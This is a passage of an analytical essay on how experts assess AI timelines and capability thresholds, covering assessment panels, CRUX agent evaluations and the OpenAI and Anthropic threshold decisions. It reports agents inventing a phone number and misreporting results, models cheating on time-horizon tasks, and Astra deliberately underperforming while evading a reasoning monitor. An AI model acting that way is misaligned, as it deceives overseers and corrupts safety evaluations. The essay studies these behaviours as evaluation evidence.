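Researchers soon tried to supply a better one. RealClimate (2008) describes the work of Pfeffer and colleagues as the first real attempt to find the limits of this kind of ice loss, using rough calculations for the glaciers that drain the ice sheets. In 2019 a team that included Oppenheimer and Roger Cooke asked 22 specialists for probability distributions and combined them by Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For a world 5°C warmer in 2100, the pooled estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise had a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm. The estimated chance of a total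 rise of over 2 metres, including other causes, was more than 5%. The IPCC drew on this study in 2021 when it described the sea-level rise it could not rule out.

The gap between 51 and 178 cm shows how unsure the specialists still were about how the ice would behave, but the engineer could now choose how much risk to accept. The IPCC could have commissioned similar estimates for its 2007 report and published them next to the consensus range, with a warning about how little evidence supported them.

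### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a scientific assessment of AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the text line by line, so they cannot remove sentences they dislike, but they have not committed themselves to the findings either.

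The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes that the writers make no specific policy recommendations. Where they disagree about the science, they mostly describe the competing possibilities and do not publish votes or individual estimates. In the clearest example, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, they think it plausible that by 2030 progress "could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

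The range is so wide because the outcome depends on factors that cannot be predicted from past trends. Shortages of data or energy could slow developers down, while AI could speed up AI research itself. An expert who expects the shortages to come first and one who expects AI to help overcome them can look at the same benchmark scores and make very different forecasts for 2030.

Bengio and his co-writers avoided the IPCC's 2007 mistake by making clear that they had not ruled out the extremes. But "plausible" is as vague here as it was in METR's review of Anthropic. An energy ministry deciding whether to approve power stations for data centres would want to know how likely a plateau is.

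The organisers could fix this with little extra work, because they already have more than 100 experts involved. They could define the three outcomes, ask each contributor privately for a probability and publish all the answers beside the agreed text. Some contributors might refuse because they consider such numbers meaningless, and the result would not be a consensus, but readers would learn whether the experts all considered a plateau unlikely or split into two camps.

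Slow publication is another weakness. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl admit that one report a year cannot keep up, and introduce shorter "Key Updates" between reports. This is a bigger problem for AI than for ice sheets. The IPCC's 2001 and 2007 reports were six years apart, but the AI models a panel assesses may be out of date by the time its report comes out.

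### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve for three years. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

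The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, its main publication so far, on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. On the report's web page, the panel promises briefs on fast-moving subjects and an annual report in time for a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The panel (2026) describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Its members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa explains that the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings that had broad scientific consensus.

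After 2007, that rule should worry readers a little, because a possibility that a third of the members take very seriously and the rest reject might be left out. The panel still warns of possible catastrophic outcomes and of the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

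The panel offers less on timelines. Its executive summary cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and adds that if this continues, agents will soon manage work that takes a programmer days or weeks. It gives no date for AGI and no probability that the trend will continue. The range is also wide, since over two years the length would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months, but only about 11-fold if it doubled every seven. The summary mentions gaps in the evidence and limits of current systems, but it describes no specific disagreement between members, although documenting disagreement is half of what the General Assembly asked for. The annual report may be better, since the members had only a few months to write this one.

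The UN panel also faces opposition from the United States, which, by the panel's own figures, has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, argues that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and decline without them. The UN panel has two American members, serving in a personal capacity, but it has no power to make American companies share information with it.

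### Twenty-two authors on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, academics and AI company employees wrote about the fastest scenario for AI progress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an *intelligence explosion* as an acceleration caused by AI that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

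They think recursive self-improvement could set off such an explosion as AI takes over more of AI research. They cite figures from Anthropic, where AI completed 1% of the research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August, with only broad human supervision. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The authors use a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version of the model, AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the AI workforce by 2ʳ. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes

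2/2ʳ = 2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the last one. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before and progress fades. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 13% less time than the one before, and if *r* is 1.9, about 46% less.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. In the simple model, however, the number of doublings of cumulative research needed for a tenfold increase in pace ranges from fewer than four at *r* = 1.9 to almost seventeen at *r* = 1.2. A modest error in the estimate could also put *r* below 1, in which case there would be no explosion.

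The paper acknowledges that other things might well hinder an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the evidence on whether a shortage would stop an explosion is mixed. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which. Training a model can take three months or more, however skilled its designers are. The paper calls the evidence preliminary overall and concludes that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent attention.

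That conclusion is a consensus, since the authors put their names to it. They include both academics and people from competing companies, which matters because researchers at the leading companies tend to take explosive growth more seriously than academics do. But "could" leaves as much room for different views as "possible" did in the *AI 2027* team's joint essay with its critics, and the paper doesn't give individual probabilities, so readers can't tell how far apart the authors are.

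The list of authors also leaves out the best-known sceptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, took no part either. Unlike the UN panel, the paper recommends policies, such as compulsory reporting by AI companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities may grow. A sceptic who accepted every factual claim might still have refused to sign because of these recommendations. Publishing the assessment separately could have shown whether any sceptics would endorse the factual claims alone.

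### Common ground on goals

Disputes about what to do can be hard to follow because people are trying to solve different problems. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for RAND, the research organisation where Delphi began, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe these debates as polarised. They argue that humanity needs two things before it can enjoy the benefits of AI: an environment in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and an international security order stable enough for anyone to build that environment.

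The two requirements depend on each other, which helps explain how two sensible people could misunderstand each other. Someone worried about a war between great powers may want her country to develop AGI first, while someone worried about losing control of AI wants every country to slow down. Each can think the other is ignoring the real danger. If Predd and colleagues are right, both have identified a real requirement, and it is useful to ask what arrangement would meet both.

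This would not bring people's AI timelines closer together. The two people might even agree that AGI will arrive in 2032, in which case studying the date would not help them. They might also accept both requirements and still disagree about which one to risk when the requirements conflict.

### Which of these is joint fact-finding?

By the definition above, none of the AI projects qualifies:

| Project | Who chose the questions | Who chose the experts | New research to settle the dispute |
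|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaraguan kidney study | The workers and the company | The workers and the company | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments set the subject, the writers decided the content | The organisers, with advisers nominated by governments and international bodies | No |
| UN panel | The General Assembly set the subject, the members decided the content | The General Assembly | No |
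| Chan and colleagues | The authors | The authors | No, apart from calculations on existing data |
| Predd and colleagues | The authors | The authors | No |

The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams comes closer to joint fact-finding than the other efforts, because opponents decided together what to write about. But they wrote down what they already believed and did not investigate anything.

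Assessment panels are still useful because a minister who knows little about AI needs a reliable summary much more than a new experiment, and a panel can write that summary without waiting for LeCun and Hinton to agree on a method. But a panel can only summarise existing evidence, and most of the important evidence on the automation of research is inside the companies. Chan and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know, including how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

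People also interpret the available evidence in opposite ways. At a workshop in July 2025, CSET found that some observers took the growing use of AI in AI companies as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. More data on how much code AI writes is unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

Computing power would be a better subject for a first attempt at joint fact-finding. Chan and colleagues cannot determine whether small experiments reveal what will work in the largest models. If they do, a large number of AI researchers could make progress without much more computing power. Otherwise, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for machines. The companies presumably have records of how ideas that worked in small experiments performed at full scale.

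Believers and sceptics could agree on how to sample these ideas, what counts as success and which auditor should examine the records. Each side would then predict the share of ideas that carried over, and say in advance how its view of an intelligence explosion would change if that share was 20% or 80%. Persuading a company to open records that it regards as trade secrets would be the difficult part. The sugar company in Nicaragua let researchers into its fields while under suspicion, but it faced pressure from its lender and from sick workers.

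## Testing AI capabilities jointly

Believers and sceptics need a company's permission to study its internal records, but they can test any AI model that is on sale. In *joint testing*, people of differing views settle the task, rules and grading of an evaluation together. They have to answer several questions before anyone sees a result:

- What does the AI have to do, and which larger claim would its success or failure support?
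- What help may people give? Getting the AI past a "prove you are human" puzzle is different from telling it which idea to try.
- How much money, time and computing power does it get, and which software connects it to its tools?
- Who grades the work, by what standard, and what happens if the AI cheats?
- Who can read the *logs*, the step-by-step record of what the AI did?
- What does each side predict, and how would each possible result change its mind?

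People who don't first specify what a test measures can end up arguing over its result even when they agree on the facts. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, who had drafted the joint essay by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams, had AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that opinions diverged sharply partly because neither project had clearly specified what it was measuring. The results were impressive evidence that agents can work productively for long periods on a well-defined job, but the software itself was less impressive, and users complained of failures on even the simplest program.

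### CRUX and its first test

The two teams had promised measurements to help show which of their predicted futures was coming. The closest thing so far seems to be CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor and Narayanan launched in 2026, but it is mostly a project of their side of the dispute. Its 17 members come from universities, nonprofits, industry and government and, according to Kapoor and colleagues, hold a range of expectations about AI. None of them wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo appears only in the acknowledgements, for conversations that informed the project, and the launch essay does not mention joint metrics. A team that consults its opponents may well design a fair test, but the opponents will find it easier to reject the result if they had no say in the rules.

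CRUX runs *open-world evaluations*. It gives an AI agent one or a few long tasks in the real world, lets people step in when something incidental blocks the agent, and studies the logs closely. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks can understate progress as well as overstate it, for instance when a website that blocks bots stops an agent that could have done the task.

In the first test, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Programmers had already tested agents' coding thoroughly, so the team asked for a simple app and was more interested in how the agent would handle Apple's certificates, forms and reviewers. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent made two errors. It could not find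 login details it already had, so a person had to help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team noticed only later.

People intervened five times during the test, but CRUX counts only one of these interventions against the agent, because the others came from Apple's requirements or faults in the set-up. All five matter to a business that wants to leave an agent unattended. The test cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app took only $25. Most of the rest was spent checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. For Apple, which may soon face thousands of automated submissions, the $25 matters more than the interventions. The team warned the company four weeks before publishing.

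### Giving agents a research question

CRUX's next published test bears more directly on AI timelines, because forecasts of explosive progress usually assume that AI will take over AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted a better test than submitting AI-written papers to a conference. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

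In what the team calls a *shadow evaluation*, an agent takes on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent cannot look up their findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can researchers measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights? | Can an alarm detect when a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed? |
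| Grader | David Africa, UK AI Security Institute | Viet Nguyen, University of Toronto |
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Model budget used, out of $3,000 | $1,130 | $1,235 |

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a method and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had web access, a separate budget for experiments and several AI reviewing tools. The agents had five days, which the team extended to six. The team also fixed a software fault and asked the agents to rewrite their drafts more clearly, but gave no advice on the research.

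Africa thought the first agent had picked its personality traits by hand and measured them badly. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which could make the agent's control over the model look better than it was. The second agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would help. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also thought the alarm the agent proposed instead largely copied earlier work.

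The agents were much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed crashing machines, and both graders noted that their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues show that both agents spent less than half of their model budgets, although they could check the balance at any time.

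Each agent could also send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over. The reviewer's performance could support forecasts of fast progress, since a company could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

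### What the team had predicted

Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the probability that an agent would receive at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, with two at 10% or less and one at 95%. Neither paper came close to a weak acceptance, so a forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.09 and a forecast of 95% has a score of about 0.90.

Ten of the twelve rightly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, but they were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, which did not happen. Seven expected it to report results selectively, but the team found no evidence of this. Some subordinate agents did make up or misreport results, and the main agent caught all five cases the team found.

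These forecasts are useful because people can't now claim to have expected results they didn't predict. They would have been more useful if respondents had also said what they would conclude about the automation of AI research if the agents succeeded and if they failed. Without those answers, readers can see who predicted the scores best, but not whether the scores should have changed anyone's AI timeline.

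### How much two rejections prove

Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a* (2026) presented the rejections as proof that AI is not ready to replace scientists in original research. Two machine-learning papers cannot support a claim about science in general, and we can't infer much from them about how often agents would succeed on similar papers. Agents that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, while agents that succeeded a tenth of the time would do so 81% of the time. Two failures are therefore about three times as likely under the lower success rate. That is decent evidence for the lower rate, but the higher one is still quite possible. The very low scores and similar mistakes in both runs make the case for a low success rate somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests.

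The grading was not independent either. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approaches, and are co-authors of the CRUX paper. Africa had also taken part in the survey, so he was grading a result he had helped to forecast. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their interpretation.

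The test had no human comparison group. The original authors spent much longer on their papers than the agents' six days, and a good researcher with the same deadline might also have produced something unpublishable. The rules may also have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit one and could not report failure instead.

A stronger agent might have done better. The team could not test Anthropic's best model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. The team repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused. The choice of software is therefore less likely to explain the first result.

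Kapoor and colleagues planned to run a new test every month or two. Princeton University, where the core team is based, says CRUX has completed several, but the research tests of July 2026 seem to be the latest with published results. The team intends to repeat the July tests with newer models and more papers.

### One model, several scores

Both sides can accept every measurement and still disagree about what an AI can do. For example, METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the attempts in which the model cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended.

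To see why the rule matters, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in three and cheats in the other three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4 out of 10, or 40% |
| Left out | 4 out of 7, or 57% |
| Counts as success | 7 out of 10, or 70% |

Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can change the horizon greatly.

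Someone who wants to delegate work to the model should count cheating as failure, since the work did not get done. Someone who wants to know what the model can do might exclude those attempts, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of useful work. At the doubling time of four to seven months that the UN panel cited, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals one and a half to nearly three years of progress, so two people could draw very different trend lines from the same logs. The two larger figures are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

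GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different *harnesses*, the software that shows a puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. The other harness includes OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with during a long task, and gives a better idea of what OpenAI's complete system can do.

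A sceptic could argue that OpenAI's engineers, rather than the model, supplied the missing 37 percentage points, and a believer could reply that the score still counts because people also do better with a notebook. If the two had bet on whether an AI would score 90% by the end of 2026 but had not specified the harness, both could now claim to have won.

### Construct validity

Opponents can avoid that kind of argument by agreeing in advance on the harness and how to treat cheating. They may still disagree about *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. For example, a multiple-choice exam may be a consistent test of medical knowledge but a poor guide to how well an AI would advise a patient who cannot describe the problem clearly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that programming agents' solutions can pass a benchmark's automatic tests even though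 the software's maintainers would reject them.

Open-world evaluations are meant to improve construct validity by making the task more like real work, but they are difficult to repeat. Apple's reviewers might treat the next app differently, and with only one run it is hard to tell whether one agent outperformed another through ability or luck.

The disagreement over the research tests is about which kind of research matters. The agents failed at choosing promising ideas, designing convincing experiments and recognising when to start over. But much of the work inside an AI company may consist of improving a predefined metric, such as training speed, and agents have beaten human experts at some such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much AI development depends on open-ended research.

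An *AI 2027* author could therefore accept both rejections and still expect explosive progress, arguing that companies don't need AI to write conference papers. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that agents are better than people at speeding up training, and reply that progress will stall unless someone has good ideas about what to try. Evidence about where the important advances in recent models came from might settle this disagreement, but repeating the test on a hundred more papers would not.

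### A result that both sides would accept

A test can count against someone's view only if she can't explain away the result. In the CRUX survey, eleven of the twelve respondents said that if an agent failed even a moderate standard, better supporting software would or might have fixed the problem. People who expect agents to succeed could say this after any failure. One remedy is to let them build and tune the agent, while the sceptics choose the research questions from a pool that both sides consider important.

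The test would also need more papers to make luck less likely to decide the result. Suppose the agents take on twenty questions and pass if they produce at least six acceptable papers. They would have about a 1% chance of passing if their true success rate is 10%, and about a 2% chance of failing if it is 50%. With a success rate of around 30%, their chance of passing would still be close to even.

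Graders should not know who wrote each paper. The organisers could mix the agents' papers with papers that human researchers wrote on the same questions in the same time, and with some good papers by people who had more time. This mix would help identify any grader who rejects everything, and it would supply the missing human comparison. The original authors could still advise on technical points, since an outsider may overlook a serious mistake. If the organisers calculate several scores, they should publish them all but say in advance which one will determine the result.

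Each side would then write down what it expects and what it would believe afterwards. Here are two invented people whose forecasts are consistent:

| | Sceptic | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agents pass | 10% | 60% | |
| Chance that AI automates most AI research by 2030 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| The same, if the agents pass | 37% | 60% | 23 points |
| The same, if the agents fail | 7% | 35% | 28 points |

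The gap between the two forecasts for 2030 narrows whatever the result of the test, because the two sides expect different results and both consider the test relevant. If either forecast would stay the same whatever the result, it is better to find that out before paying for twenty runs. Kirgis and colleagues say they would welcome adversarial collaborations on follow-up studies, which would let the *AI 2027* authors object to the design before they know the result.

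## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed

Even a test that believers and sceptics both accept would only measure what an AI can do. A capability threshold determines whether its developer then has to take precautions. The leading AI companies have mostly written their own thresholds, and they also decide whether their models have crossed them.

### The parts of a threshold

It helps to separate five things that people tend to run together. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for hacking, and the Critical one breaks down like this:

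| Part | The question it answers | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What could the AI do that would be dangerous? | Break into well-protected critical systems without human help |
| Measurement | What do testers observe? | Scores on hacking tests, and attacks on real software in a laboratory |
| Line | How much is enough? | "Many" such systems |
| Standard of proof | How sure does the company have to be? | Unable to rule it out (August 2026), then believing it (September 2026) |
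| Response | What happens next? | Tighter security, more monitoring and limits on who can use the model |

People can agree on a test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate, and a model breaks into 4 of the 20 systems that testers give it. If Ines and Jonas both accept this result, and both began by thinking every success rate equally likely, they should now see about a 20% chance that the model's true rate is 30% or more. Ines thinks a company should act only when a crossing is more likely than not, so she says the model has not crossed the threshold. Jonas thinks the company should act unless the chance is below 5%, so he would treat the threshold as crossed.

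More tests might settle their disagreement, but better forecasting would not, because they already agree on every number. They disagree about the standard of proof, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A third person could accept the same result but reject the threshold itself, arguing that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time is dangerous enough if it can try thousands of systems a day.

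### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical model on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the level. A model does so if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find *zero-day* flaws (ones the software's makers do not know about) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention;
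- given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

This doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later, with the most advanced hacking abilities available only to a small group of testers. The declaration only delayed Astra, because OpenAI's policy allows a Critical model to go on sale if the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

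OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out most of the evidence:

| Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code | 100% | Astra may have met the flaws in training, and in one task it recalled a different flaw and used that |
| OpenAI's newer version, with recently disclosed flaws | Much better than the previous model, and Astra found two unknown flaws | OpenAI built and ran the test |
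| Attack on a widely used browser | Working attack after 29 hours | That build lacked some protections, though Astra broke the official release after 12 more hours |
| Attack on an operating system | Full control of the machine within 12 hours | The attacker has to have an ordinary account on the machine already |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the previous model | No success against fully hardened targets |

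Someone could accept every row and still dispute the conclusion. OpenAI's experts report attacks on one browser and one operating system, which is not obviously "many". Irregular's tests add phones and cloud databases to the list, but Astra solved none of their seven hardest challenges. A strict reader might say that Astra can break into some well-protected systems and OpenAI should have stayed with "cannot rule out".

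The test conditions also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, the targets' source code and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. As OpenAI points out, evaluations give a lower bound, since better tools or more time could reveal abilities that a test missed. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out, but a failed one may only reflect the set-up, so the successes deserve more weight. OpenAI's decision therefore looks sensible, even though its reading of "many" is rather generous.

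### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones.

Anthropic used different standards of proof for the two thresholds. For CB-1, it treats a model as having passed if there is serious doubt about whether it has. Anthropic (2026) concedes in the model summaries on its website that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. It nevertheless treats Opus 5.5 as having passed, because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that it treated the same way, and it adds filters that block dangerous requests.

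Anthropic based its CB-2 decision on weaknesses that experts found when they probed Opus 5.5 for dangerous help. The model struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users without expertise in the subject did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts.

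A biologist could agree about all of these weaknesses and still be worried, because a team with one competent scientist might catch the mistakes and save months on everything else. Whether that would cross the threshold depends on Anthropic's wording, which has changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, records that CB-2 used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish.

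Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly sped up a competent team without being able to replace its best scientist could plausibly cross the old threshold and not the new one. The weaknesses Anthropic found in the model it assessed are mainly reasons to doubt that the model could replace such a scientist, so they count for more under the new wording.

Anthropic has given Opus 5.5 the wider restrictions on biological research that it already applied to two earlier models, so deciding that the model has crossed CB-2 would change less than one might expect. Someone who thinks it has crossed the threshold would still need to explain what Anthropic should do differently.

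### Where the cut-off scores come from

OpenAI attaches numbers to its biological thresholds. For the High level, which is about helping novices to create known threats, it compares the model with scientists who took the same test. The cut-off is usually the 80th percentile of their scores. OpenAI's safety training makes Astra refuse many of the questions, so the company also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers:

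| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra passes the third test depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI cautiously assumes that Astra might have known the answers it withheld, so it uses the higher figure and counts three of the four tests as passed. As a precaution, it then treats the model as High, though it notes that laboratory studies might eventually lead it to revise that decision.

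Some tests for the Critical level, which covers novel threats and dangerous work that the AI could complete without people, have no human comparison. In one of them, the model predicts how small changes to a protein will affect its function. OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It used the same kind of survey for two other tests and had surveyed 20 experts for two older ones.

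These surveys seem to be the closest thing to a published Delphi study of where a capability threshold should lie, though the resemblance is weak. OpenAI reports the cut-offs and the number of experts but not the experts' answers, so all fourteen might have said something near 0.60, or half might have said 0.35 and half 0.85. OpenAI also admits that setting the cut-offs is difficult.

The difference could matter for the protein test. Astra's best score was 0.40, so any higher cut-off gives the same verdict, but an expert who favoured 0.35 would say Astra had crossed the threshold. On another Critical test, about the protein shells of viruses, Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600, so a fairly small difference of opinion could reverse the result. OpenAI could easily publish the fourteen answers, which would let readers see how robust each verdict is. A second round, with the experts'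 reasons attached, would make the process a real Delphi exercise.

The older tests give another reason not to rely too much on the cut-offs. In one, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, against a cut-off of 30%. Since exactly one protein in each set was right, picking at random would presumably have scored about 20%, so the result may reflect the test more than Astra's knowledge of biology. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model worked out the number of right answers from a variable's name.

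A capable model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Because Astra was following instructions, this is not evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, so a score below the threshold is somewhat less reassuring than it used to be.

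### What biologists forecast, and what novices did

A cut-off score is useful only if crossing it makes the world more dangerous. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year. The Institute then asked what the risk would be if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on the virology test that OpenAI also uses. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% a year.

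If those rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second. That is a large difference to base on one test, and it gives a government an estimate of how much a crossing matters, which a test score alone does not. The median expert also thought that screening synthetic DNA orders and putting safeguards on AI models would together bring the annual risk back down to about 0.4%.

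Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach this level before 2030, but tests run with SecureBio, the nonprofit that created the virology test, suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. Panels have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress on other benchmarks.

Taken literally, their conditional forecasts implied that they should have moved to 1.5% after learning this. They could reasonably object that they had been picturing the AI of the 2030s, which would be better at many things besides this test, and that a model could match virologists on written questions without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. The second objection is again about construct validity, and a randomised trial published in 2026 tested it directly.

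The trial gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

This was a much more realistic test than a written exam, and the AI group's completion rate was no higher. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate to about 13%, a trial this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Overall, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

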